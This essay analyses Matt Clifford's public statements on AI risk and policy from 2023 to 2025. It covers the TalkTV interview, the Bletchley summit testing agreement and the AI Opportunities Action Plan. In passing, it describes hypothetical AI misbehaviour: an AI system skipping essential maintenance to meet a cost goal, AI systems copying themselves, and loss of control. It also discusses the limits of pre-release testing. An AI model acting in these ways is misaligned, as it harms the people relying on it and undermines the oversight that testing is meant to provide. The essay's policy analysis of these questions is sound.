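# Matt Clifford's public statements on AI risk and opportunity, 2023 to 2026

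## Clifford's background and the June 2023 TalkTV interview

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who has advised two prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, on artificial intelligence. He has degrees from Cambridge and MIT, worked as a consultant at McKinsey, and in 2011 co-founded Entrepreneur First (now Entrepreneurs First), which recruits talented individuals, helps them find co-founders and invests in their companies. In 2022, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, the government chose him as founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an £800 million public funder of high-risk research modelled on the American agency DARPA. By June 2023 he was also helping Sunak set up the Foundation Model Taskforce. He later represented Sunak at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, wrote an AI plan for Starmer's government and, in September 2026, joined the AI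 company Anthropic.

Foundation models are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very large bodies of data. The UK government's April 2023 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, presented the taskforce as a way to build British capability in these models faster and make them safe. Clifford's formal role was small. He was to advise the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary while they looked for a chair, according to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). They named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June, less than two weeks after the TalkTV interview, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The official list of Clifford's posts in the technology department, the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, starts only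 in August 2023. Newspapers were therefore right to call him Sunak's AI adviser, but the job was temporary and concerned one taskforce.

Clifford's influence went beyond his formal role. He writes on his website that he led the design work for the taskforce, which later became the government's AI testing institute. Patricia Clarke's profile for The Observer, *Matt Clifford* (2025), traced his role back to the summer of 2022, when the investor Reid Hoffman, then on the board of OpenAI, showed him an early demonstration of ChatGPT. Clifford asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments. Hoffman had not, and Clifford brokered a meeting between Sunak and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Clifford later told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other, but until 2023 "they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic". He thought he could fill the gap. He was also close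 to the industry through his investment firm, Entrepreneur First, which Hoffman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both backed.

### The extinction statement

About a week before the interview, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Some 350 people had signed it, among them Altman, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had just left Google. The statement gave no explanation of how AI might cause extinction or estimate of when, so people with quite different fears could sign it. By 1 June one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), was already having second thoughts. "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*.

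Three terms help sort out what Clifford said about AI risk. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in a cyber or biological attack. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects. Misuse and loss of control could each cause a disaster on that scale, but either could also cause a much smaller one. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen and killed ten thousand people, that would be a terrible misuse of AI, but humanity would survive it.

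### What he told TalkTV

Tom Newton Dunn interviewed Clifford on TalkTV's *First Edition* on Monday 5 June 2023. The Press Association, the British news agency, published the longest set of quotations, which appeared in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*. LBC (2023) posted the same text at 23:14 that night. Other outlets reported remarks that the agency left out. His wording is therefore well documented, but the order of his remarks is partly guesswork.

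Clifford divided the risks into near-term and long-term ones, as people in the industry often do. He said the near-term risks were "actually pretty scary" and that you can "use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons" or to mount large cyber attacks. His claim that AI could already be misused in these ways was arguably the boldest he made in the interview. Several outlets quoted it, but none printed an example to support it.

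He was more careful about the long-term risk. He thought "the letter writers were talking about" an existential danger that would begin once humans had created "a new species, an intelligence that is greater than humans", but he did not say how far he shared their fear. He put the prediction that machines would overtake human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning among the fastest forecasts, but he added that AI systems were becoming "more and more capable at an ever increasing rate".

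The interviewer then asked Clifford what percentage chance he would give that AI could wipe out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he said.

That answer commits him to very little, since one in a million and one in two are both more than zero. He immediately returned to biological weapons and cyber attacks, where he saw threats "that could kill many humans – not all humans", and these could come "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years' time". The line that made the headlines was his way of moving off a question about extinction, and he said "not all humans" to distinguish these threats from it.

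Clifford said the thing to work on was learning "how to control these models because right now we don't". Control here includes preventing misuse as well as rogue behaviour, since a developer who cannot predict what a model will do cannot reliably stop it from helping a would-be bioterrorist, or promise that a far more capable successor will stay under human direction. Clifford gave a similar answer about what kept him up at night. He said the people who build the most capable systems "freely admit that they don't understand exactly how" those systems come to behave as they do, according to Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts UK government advisor*. He spoke only conditionally about machines smarter than people, saying that if we try to build one and don't know how to control it, all sorts of risks follow.

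Clifford wanted global regulation because he thought national rules would not be enough, and The National reported that he wanted countries such as Russia and China to hear the same message. He compared the moment to the start of Covid-19, when people found it easy to dismiss a warning about something unfamiliar. DailyAI's *UK AI task force adviser warns about AI threat to humanity* (2023) quotes him as saying there were "two years to get in place a framework" for controlling and regulating very large models. In his published remarks, he did not say what the framework should contain.

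Clifford also said that, if things went right, AI might cure diseases, make the economy more productive and help make it carbon-neutral. Press coverage gave these benefits a sentence or two, mostly near the end.

### What the headlines did to it

The best-known version of the story is The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*. The quoted words are Clifford's own, but the rest of the headline changes their meaning.

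Clifford claimed that the models he expected by mid-2025 would be capable enough for someone to carry out a mass killing with them. The headline applied his two-year timeline to the deaths instead of the models, and it presented AI as the killer, leaving out the people who would have to plan and carry out an attack. Because his claim was about what models would make possible, checking it requires evidence of what they could do. An absence of deaths by June 2025 would neither disprove nor prove it.

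Other outlets varied in accuracy. The Press Association's headline, on technology that could help to produce killer weapons within two years, was close to what Clifford had said. The Independent's opening paragraph, which said AI could become "powerful enough" to kill many people in that time, was more accurate than its headline. Global's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'* was less accurate. It reported that AI could both overtake human intelligence and kill many people within two years, combining the timescale he had called bullish with the threat he had tied to misuse. This implied that a superhuman AI could kill people within two years, which he had not said. Mugglehead reported a forecast as Clifford's own prediction, though he had placed it at the fast end of the range.

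Clifford was partly responsible for this. In a single interview, he gave two years as the time until dangerous misuse, the time left to build a regulatory framework and, on the bullish view, the time until machines would surpass people. The National also quoted him as telling TalkTV that, without early thought about safety, the world would have systems in two years that were "very powerful indeed". Several sub-editors conflated these claims, an easy mistake when short of time.

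Verdict wrongly reported that Clifford believed there was a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out the whole of humanity. The Press Association text has "not zero" in both The Irish Times and LBC, and The Independent printed the same words. Because Verdict dropped the "not", its article is not evidence that he ruled out extinction in 2023.

At a technology conference the next day, Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, said that people who talked only about a "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing in medical research and on climate change. His point about balance was reasonable, but he was responding to a fear of machines turning on people, while the warning Clifford had put a date on was about people using machines as weapons. Sunak's spokesman told reporters that the government was "not complacent about the risks of AI" and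 that the technology also offered significant opportunities. Sunak was about to fly to Washington, where he planned to propose an international AI watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a shared research body like the physics laboratory CERN. Clifford had called for global rules but, in the remarks that outlets printed, had not named an institution to make them. Labour, then in opposition, wanted to bar companies from working on advanced AI without a licence.

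A more basic criticism concerned the government's change of direction more than Clifford's television remarks. In *What's the rush*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complained that ministers had published a white paper that amounted to doing nothing about AI, then changed course after OpenAI's chief executive and others began pushing a "doomer" narrative. He feared that the taskforce would waste a good part of its £100 million. If he was right, the problem with Clifford's warning was less its wording than its source, since a government adviser with close ties to the firms building the technology was passing on their alarm. His argument is about motive and influence, and it leaves open whether models could soon help someone make a weapon.

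### The correction

Clifford responded on Twitter that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the British engineering institution. In the same sentence, the IET described him as having said that AI could kill many humans within two years. He wrote, according to Verdict, that "Short and long-term risks of AI are real" and that it was "right to think hard and urgently about mitigating them". He added that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here", and that it was important to be able to communicate it.

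In the words these two outlets published, Clifford withdrew nothing he had said on air. He still said the near-term risks were real, and he did not take back the two-year horizon for dangerous models, the "not zero" remark or the admission that nobody knew how to control these systems. He rejected other people's summary of his comments, and he had a good case for doing so.

Clifford's correction was still weak because he did not say which part of the headlines was wrong. A reader who saw only his tweets could not tell whether he objected to the date, to the idea that AI itself would do the killing, or to the neglect of AI's benefits. He could have settled this by adding that he expected models within two years that could help people carry out very deadly attacks. Because he appealed to nuance instead, readers could keep their own interpretations, including that he was backing down.

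### What he had written before

Clifford's newsletter, *Thoughts in Between*, shows that his worries about AI predate both his government job and the wave of alarm that followed ChatGPT. In *Issue #59*, from around spring 2019, he recommended an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that described two ways AI might go badly wrong without killer robots. In the first, machine learning keeps getting better at goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of what people care about, until people can no longer steer society. In the second, society relies so heavily on these systems that it grows fragile and then suddenly breaks. Clifford called the essay "sober, measured". He later praised, in *TiB 160*, an Oxford paper on what the early days of nuclear weapons could teach governments about AI.

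By early 2022 Clifford was more direct. In *TiB 199*, he wrote that the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence is easy to mock but "seems plausibly one of the most important problems facing the world". He introduced his readers to alignment, the problem of getting a machine that is smarter than us to act in line with our interests and values. A week later, in *TiB 200*, he discussed a new OpenAI method in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns from the rankings. He thought it promising but wrote that it "in no way means that the alignment problem is solved", and argued that people would want formal proof that very powerful models would or would not produce certain outcomes. He made the same point more briefly on TalkTV when he said "Right now we don't".

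Clifford's sense of urgency also predated the interview. In February 2023 Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a thread arguing that AI progress had begun to compound. Clifford called the thread important and picked out a line about having "a very tiny sliver of time" to prepare.

The 2019 and 2022 posts focus on loss of control, the worry that machines will pursue the wrong goals. Unlike the interview, they do not discuss biological weapons or hacking. Clifford's emphasis on misuse seems newer and may have begun with his advisory work.

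Clifford also spoke about subjects other than risk in those months. In March 2023, ten weeks before his interview with Newton Dunn, he told Eleanor Warnock (2023), in *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF’s Matt Clifford*, that the government had asked him to help it work out which AI capabilities the British state should own rather than just have access to. He advised against building a state competitor to OpenAI, partly because salaries for the best researchers had reached seven figures. He thought public money might do some good in alignment research, which he called "undersupplied by the market". Of the European Union's AI policy, he said that the real question was whether to be "an AI taker or an AI maker", and that regulating AI without building it was probably the wrong strategy.

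## The position he set out around the Bletchley summit: test the most powerful models first

In June 2023 Sunak promised to host an international summit on AI safety. On 10 August the UK government announced, in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* (2023), that Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, would be the Prime Minister's representatives. This was a much bigger job than the one Clifford had held when he spoke to TalkTV. He and Black had to persuade governments, companies and researchers to agree on a shared approach to the risks. Clifford's appointment ended with the summit on 2 November, according to the UK government's list of his posts. The next day he joined the advisory board of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the successor to the taskforce, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

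The summit brought about 100 people to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. It covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities nobody fully knows before developers build them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the event would concentrate on two risks, misuse and loss of control. It said misinformation, bias and mass automation mattered too, but that existing international bodies and national governments were best placed to deal with them. In a Q&A for a government website after the summit, Clifford named misuse and loss of control as the two biggest risks for the world.

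Clifford gave his fullest explanation to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, two days before he left the job (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who gave evidence with him, took most of the questions on government policy, so Clifford was free to talk about the technology and the summit.

### Why governments should test first

Clifford began his case with the rising investment in AI models. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost OpenAI about $60 million to train. He expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. He said he could think of no comparable moment in twelve years of investing in new technology. More investment generally brought more capability, but neither the government nor the developers could predict what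 a new model would be able to do, particularly in specific fields. By default, a very broad range of people could use it, including some who wished Britain harm.

So somebody had to find out what a model could do after its developers had trained it and before they released it. To make this case, Clifford only had to show that nobody could rule out the 2024 models being dangerous. This claim is more modest than the one he made on TalkTV and much easier to defend, because checking would have been sensible even if the models turned out to be harmless.

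Clifford gave two reasons for not leaving the testing to the companies. The first was that private companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. The second was competition. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly in-house with a few outside contractors, and Clifford thought that was responsible, but he doubted it would wait so long again. It had been the only significant company with a chatbot of this kind. It had since gained competitors, and longer testing meant a longer wait for customers. Mian added that companies should not be "marking their own homework", a phrase he took from Sunak.

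Clifford also said that governments should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, testers could work through the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, testers should be able to do that too, because someone might fine-tune it for a malign purpose. If the company meant to publish the whole model, testers needed the whole model. AISI had therefore not asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to run a copy. The MP Stephen Metcalfe worried that a model might learn from the testers' questions about weapons. Clifford replied that AISI's agreements stopped companies from using those questions in future versions.

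This approach is well suited to guarding against misuse by ordinary users. It helps less if someone steals the weights, or if a system starts to misbehave inside the company before release.

### What he meant by safety

When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked for a definition of safety, Clifford gave a two-part answer. The first part concerned what powerful systems can do, who has access to them and how to limit that access appropriately. The second was how closely a system's response to what a user types matches what the user intended.

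A system can be safe by one part of the definition and unsafe by the other. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what its user wants, so it is unsafe only by the first part. If an electricity company asks an AI system to cut costs and the system does it by skipping essential maintenance, the system is unsafe by the second part, even though nobody meant any harm.

The second part reflected a bigger worry, which Clifford mentioned only briefly, about what happens when people put "more and more of our societal and economic processes" under the control of AI. He had been interested in this since at least 2019, when he recommended Paul Christiano's essay to his newsletter readers. But what he defined is less than full loss of control, since people can usually switch off a system that merely misunderstands its user.

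### How great he thought the danger was

Clifford argued for testing the most powerful models first, but he told the committee in November that the risk from the models of the day was "relatively low". He was referring to large cyber attacks and to planning a biological attack from start to finish, and he said it was still an open question whether models could help with either. In June he had told TalkTV that people could already use AI to create new recipes for biological weapons. Both statements could be true, since having a recipe is far from carrying out an attack, but the November one was much less alarming, and he did not explain the difference.

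He was also clearer about human-level AI than he had been on television, where he had only called a two-year forecast bullish. He now said he did not expect AI to match people across all domains "next year or the year after", but that very intelligent people at the forefront of the field thought it "totally possible" within the decade. He said it would be "a shock to our entire way of thinking about life". He thought machine sentience extremely unlikely and mostly irrelevant, because someone killed by a killer robot would not care whether it was sentient.

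A few months later, Clifford told the podcast *ChinaTalk* that he was "not a doomer on AI in the way that some people are". He did not find it very helpful to argue over the probability of doom, but he could not see how anyone could confidently rule out change on the scale of the Reformation. He wanted people to prepare for several possible futures, including ones they thought unlikely, and his "not zero" on TalkTV seems to reflect the same thinking.

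### What governments and companies agreed

On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, but set no limits on what anyone could build.

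Clifford told MPs that the summit's biggest achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda. He admitted that in the summer his team would probably have been happy with that alone. When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, he said it was a communiqué and "not a treaty".

The agreement closest to his own argument came on the second day. By his account, nine leading AI developers agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The developers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, along with the EU. The UK government called the agreement a "ground-breaking plan".

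The published wording is softer than Clifford's description. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and expressed a "shared ambition" to do so. They agreed that testing should happen both before and after release, but no company promised to hand over a particular model, or to hold one back if testers found something alarming. The participants did want tests to cover more than Clifford described, including "significant societal harms" as well as threats to national security.

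He acknowledged to MPs that the companies did not have to comply. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," he said. He argued that they had entered into the agreement in good faith, and that three of the leading laboratories had already promised the taskforce access to their models that summer. Officials were then negotiating the detailed contracts. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it does not address the commercial pressure that he had just told the committee would push companies to cut their own testing short. The same pressure could push them to abandon a voluntary agreement.

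China took no part in the testing agreement. Aaron Bell, another MP on the committee, asked whether there had been a dispute. Clifford said no, and that the organisers had always planned a session for like-minded countries only, because the testing was intrusive and depended on long-standing security co-operation. He also said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and that western ones did not serve customers inside it. This second reason was weaker, because people in any country can download an open-source model. Clifford told the same hearing that critics of such models call their release "irreversible proliferation".

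Clifford later said on *ChinaTalk* that the summit had two layers, a thin one that was global and a thicker one among western countries. He thought even the thin layer had depended on good timing. China had felt well behind in AI in late 2023, and he was not sure it would have signed six months later, when its companies had recovered some confidence. On a visit to Beijing before the summit, he had found researchers discussing much the same dangers as western researchers, including AI systems that could copy themselves.

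The countries also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and loosely modelled on the UN climate panel's work. South Korea agreed to host another summit in about six months, and France one in about a year. Clifford called the six-month gap "a bit of a coup", since an annual meeting would have been too slow to keep up with the technology.

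### Distant risks and present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a "missed opportunity". As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, they thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. They wanted ministers to deal with problems that already existed, such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender turning people down because of their postcode. They also objected to the guest list. Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape the future of AI.

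Clifford defended the summit's guest list and may have helped draw it up. He announced that only about 100 people could attend and attributed the limit to the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. UKTN (2023) reported that the places would go to ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society representatives.

Clifford had a good answer to the charge that the risks were remote. Slaughter and May's *What can we learn from the UK's AI Summit?* recorded him saying at a public event that week that the summit had been about models due in 2024, not "killer robots". He told the committee that he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because twelve months was a long time in AI. It was odd to call the danger remote if a model that could help with a cyber attack might arrive within a year.

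But the letter was also about priorities, and Clifford's answer on that was less convincing. Clark asked him whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he said. He pointed out that one of the summit's sessions had covered harms to society, and that AISI had opened it by demonstrating a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. That counts in his favour, but officials had written beforehand that bias was best left to other forums. Later in the hearing, Clifford said that how far to treat bias as a safety issue was a big unanswered question, then called it "semantics". By his own estimate, the catastrophic risk from existing models was low, while the bias AISI demonstrated was already present. Even if it was right to devote a summit to the more extreme danger, it is understandable that people already facing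 bias felt left out.

Ministers had just decided to rely on existing regulators and leave an AI bill out of the King's Speech, the government's programme of new laws. Clark compared this unfavourably with a recent American executive order, which set out detailed work on matters such as policing and tenant screening. Clifford defended the British approach, saying that outside frontier AI, MPs should think of AI's impact "as one of scale rather than one of kind". Clifford assumed the Electoral Commission could already intervene if someone faked a photograph of Clark, with or without AI, to put off his voters. He thought regulators might need more staff and skills, but generally not new powers.

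Clark replied that this was worth checking rather than assuming. His colleague Katherine Fletcher pointed out that convincing fakes had been rare because they took a lot of skill and time to make. A regulator that can handle one fake a month may be unable to handle a thousand a day under the same law. Clifford would presumably call that a shortage of capacity, and he may have been right about the law. But he admitted that he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission, and Mian could not tell the committee whether the Commission had the powers it needed.

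Clark told PoliticsHome that his committee counted existential risk among twelve risks, and he asked what the government would do about "the here and now risks".

### Big companies, small companies and innovation

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The open letter came close to alleging this when it complained about corporations that built frontier systems and "now seek to shape the rules". In a post that Dazed (2023) reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, openly accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He feared that talk of catastrophe would help people who wanted to ban open AI research.

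Clifford told MPs he disagreed that the big developers had captured the process, because they faced more scrutiny than anybody else. He said the summit's approach was that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". Small firms did not have to give anyone access to their models, while some of the world's largest companies did.

This answers the crudest form of the charge, that large companies use regulation to burden small competitors, but does not fully answer LeCun's. Large companies can live with testing, particularly voluntary testing they help design. A rule against publishing powerful models would hurt their open-source rivals far more. Clifford did not propose such a rule. He set out both sides of the open-source argument for the committee and called it one of the hardest questions for policymakers. The summit had also included Meta and Mistral,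 which both published models. But his closeness to the industry, with Hassabis among the backers of his investment firm, made him an awkward person to rebut the charge.

Fletcher feared the opposite, that MPs who did not understand the technology would regulate it badly and stifle innovation. Clifford said people had often asked him why an entrepreneur would emphasise safety. He answered that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI", apparently meaning that people would only adopt AI they thought safe. When Fletcher pressed him about small companies, he agreed that loading them with safety checks would be "a huge risk", so he wanted the checks at what he called the model layer. He said a small business would never spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its own model. It would build a product on one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and it needed to know that the developer had made that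 model safe. He thought companies that were not building frontier models should be left alone to "go to the races".

The division of labour makes sense, since one thorough test of a widely used model can spare thousands of businesses from repeating it. The claim about adoption is weaker. Clifford had begun his evidence by noting that many of the MPs would have used ChatGPT, and they had not waited for a government to test it. He may well have been right about hospitals or banks, which have more to lose. But if people will use a product before anyone outside the company has checked it properly, the market won't ensure that testing happens, so the case for compulsory testing is stronger than the one he made.

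### Critics who wanted him to go further

In October the online post *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023) criticised the organisers' plans for not mentioning existential risk at all. It also quoted Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought the summit was "primarily concerned with existential risks" and that fears of AI soon ending the world had no basis in reality. The organisers had chosen to focus on misuse and loss of control, but had not said how large a disaster they had in mind.

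The Bletchley Declaration did not settle the question, because governments went no further than the word "catastrophic". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted this in *On the UK Summit* (2023), but he thought the wording was about as good as could reasonably be expected and the summit was well worth having.

He also relayed a more serious objection from the campaign group PauseAI, which welcomed testing before release but argued that governments would eventually have to regulate before training. Bengio, whom Britain had just recruited to lead its scientific report, had likewise called on developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems. Testing before release is early enough to address misuse, because attackers cannot use a model that is still inside the laboratory. It may be too late to prevent loss of control, since a sufficiently capable system could do damage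 while its developers were still training or testing it. Clifford had named loss of control as one of the two great risks, but the remedy he offered MPs mainly addressed misuse.

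## The position he set out from 2024: growth, national capability and security

Clifford's next job for the government was about using AI rather than testing it. Labour won the July 2024 election, and that month the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned him to write a plan for making the most of AI in Britain. Kyle confirmed the commission to MPs on 13 January 2025, the day the plan came out (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). Starmer endorsed the plan in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response*, and Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser.

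The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is an official document, so it is weaker evidence of Clifford's personal views than an interview would be. But he wrote parts of it in the first person, including the main judgement about where AI was heading, and Kyle signed only the foreword.

### An "asymmetric bet"

Clifford began from the same premise as in 2023, that developers kept putting more resources into their models and getting more capable ones. He wrote that they had trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he thought a similar increase was likely by 2029. In 2023 he had treated this trend as a reason to test models before release, but he now treated it as a reason to invest. If progress continued, he expected AI to be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national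 security" by 2029.

He admitted that nobody could be certain of this, but argued for what he called an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing AI and from having better infrastructure and more skilled people. If it continued, a country would need a stake in advanced AI to help shape "the future of science, technology and work" rather than watch others make those decisions. He therefore thought the risks of doing too little were "much greater than the risks from the opposite".

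It is a good argument because it works even for people who doubt the forecasts, but losing the bet could cost more than he allowed. A footnote to the plan predicts that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips will buy eight times as much computing. Clifford's point was that a twentyfold expansion would cost much less than twenty times as much. But by the same figure, a government that buys early pays a high price for equipment that newer chips will soon outperform, which matters in a country with what he called "a tight fiscal situation".

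In making this bet, Clifford also considered only Britain's position. He weighed the risk of Britain investing too little against the risk of investing too much, and left out the dangers of the technology itself. He could fairly have replied to this objection that American companies would build the technology at much the same speed whatever Britain did.

### Computing power and public services

Clifford wanted Britain to get its computing power from machines that the public sector owned or controlled, domestic private data centres, and partnerships with friendly countries. He recommended that ministers expand the AI Research Resource, a public computing network for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. For private developers, he proposed AI Growth Zones with quicker planning decisions and faster access to electricity, and suggested the Atomic Energy Authority's site at Culham as an early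 one.

The plan would expand public computing twentyfold, but it also assumes that the need for computing will grow fourfold every year. At that rate the need grows about a thousandfold in five years, and a twentyfold expansion covers little more than the first two. Clifford conceded that Britain would have to "run to stand still". Public machines could allow academics and start-ups to keep working on AI, but they were never going to match those of OpenAI or Google, and he expected private money to pay for most of the computing the country needed.

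Clifford recommended trying AI in public services through small, quick pilots and then expanding the ones that worked. Some teachers were already using AI to cut the fifteen or more hours a week they spent on planning and marking. The Department for Education had piloted a marking tool that was 92% accurate on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds. A £21 million fund was paying for tools to help doctors read chest scans in 66 NHS hospital trusts. Clifford also wanted the state to use its buying power to help start-ups, for example by paying them for each round of a tender they got through.

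The evidence for Clifford's larger estimates was weak. He cited interviews with business leaders for his claim that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time. The estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 came from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. Nobody had good figures yet, so he was right to tell departments to evaluate their pilots rigorously and publish the results.

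### "Makers" and "takers"

The most ambitious part of the plan concerned British companies. Clifford wrote that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He had used these terms since at least March 2023, when he applied them to the European Union. That November he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "AI takers and AI makers" was one of the big questions the Bletchley summit had left open. He was worried that only a few companies, all in the United States, London or China, could afford to train the most powerful models, and he asked where that left the global south.

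By January 2025 he was using the same words for a national goal. The two uses are compatible but reflect different concerns. If Britain became a maker, the market would be slightly less concentrated, but most of the world would still be takers.

Clifford proposed a new unit called UK Sovereign AI. It would invest in companies, set up joint ventures, and offer firms computing power, public data and help bringing in talent from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their technology. His models were Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both known for steering industry. The proposal was more interventionist than anything he had said in 2023, although he still did not want a state-run rival to OpenAI.

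Clifford wrote that whoever decided how AI systems operated, "including their approach to safety", would have great influence over people's lives, and that to have a say, Britain needed companies at the frontier. This is plausible, since a government can inspect and regulate a company on its own territory far more easily than one in California. But a government that owns part of a company also has a reason to regulate it leniently, which Clifford did not discuss.

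He was also vague about what made a company British. He counted DeepMind among the "local winners", although Google owned it, and he allowed the new unit to work with foreign companies already at the frontier. A year later, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, ministers had named five Growth Zones and given the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. That could help many start-ups but could not pay for a British equivalent of OpenAI, since it is near the bottom of the range he had given MPs in 2023 for the cost of training a single 2024 model.

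### What he wrote about safety and regulation

In one of his fifty recommendations, Clifford asked the government to "continue to support and grow" AISI and to expand its research on model testing, the foundations of AI safety and making society more resilient. He praised it as the first such institute to test frontier models before release, and called its success a growing source of international influence for Britain. In another recommendation, he asked for more funding, partly through AISI's grants, for tools that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim.

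He also wrote that it was "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". This went further than his 2023 evidence, in which he defended a voluntary agreement and the absence of an AI bill. He didn't say what the rules should be, only that they should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. Ministers could take this as a reason to protect AISI's access to models by making it compulsory, or to keep any law light so that companies would continue to co-operate.

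The plan does not mention biological weapons, extinction or loss of control, though Clifford had previously worried about catastrophe. The omission is not very surprising, because Kyle had asked him for a plan about opportunities. Clifford predicted that systems able to reason, plan and act towards a goal would arrive "very soon", but he discussed their economic consequences and not how they might go wrong. The closest he came to discussing catastrophe was to say that government must protect people from AI's "most significant risks", with particular consideration for marginalised groups, without "blocking the path" to AI's potential.

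Many industry regulators have a legal duty to take economic growth into account, known as the Growth Duty, and Clifford saw supporting innovation as part of it. He wanted ministers to fund regulators' AI expertise and tell them to enable safe innovation. He also wanted more "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Every regulator, he thought, should publish a yearly report on how it had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, with figures such as how long it took to make licensing decisions.

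Clifford did not ask regulators to report the harm they had prevented as well. A regulator that has to report its licensing times every year, but not the accidents it avoided, will be tempted to concentrate on speed. In an essay Clifford had recommended in 2019, Paul Christiano warned that machines could likewise focus on what is measured and neglect the rest.

Clifford suggested that if regulators still proved too cautious, the government should consider a central body with "higher risk tolerance". This body could license trials of AI products even where a sector's rules forbade them, and would take on the liability if something went wrong. For instance, if an aviation regulator refused to let a company test delivery drones over a town, the central body could allow it anyway. He proposed starting small, and only if the evidence showed a need. He had told MPs in 2023 that regulators generally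 did not need new powers, but the biggest new power in his plan would let the central body set aside regulators' rules.

### Ministers rename AISI

On 13 February 2025, a month after the plan came out, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Kyle called the change "the logical next step" and said it would help Britain deal with people who wanted to use AI against the country. The institute kept its work on security risks and gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

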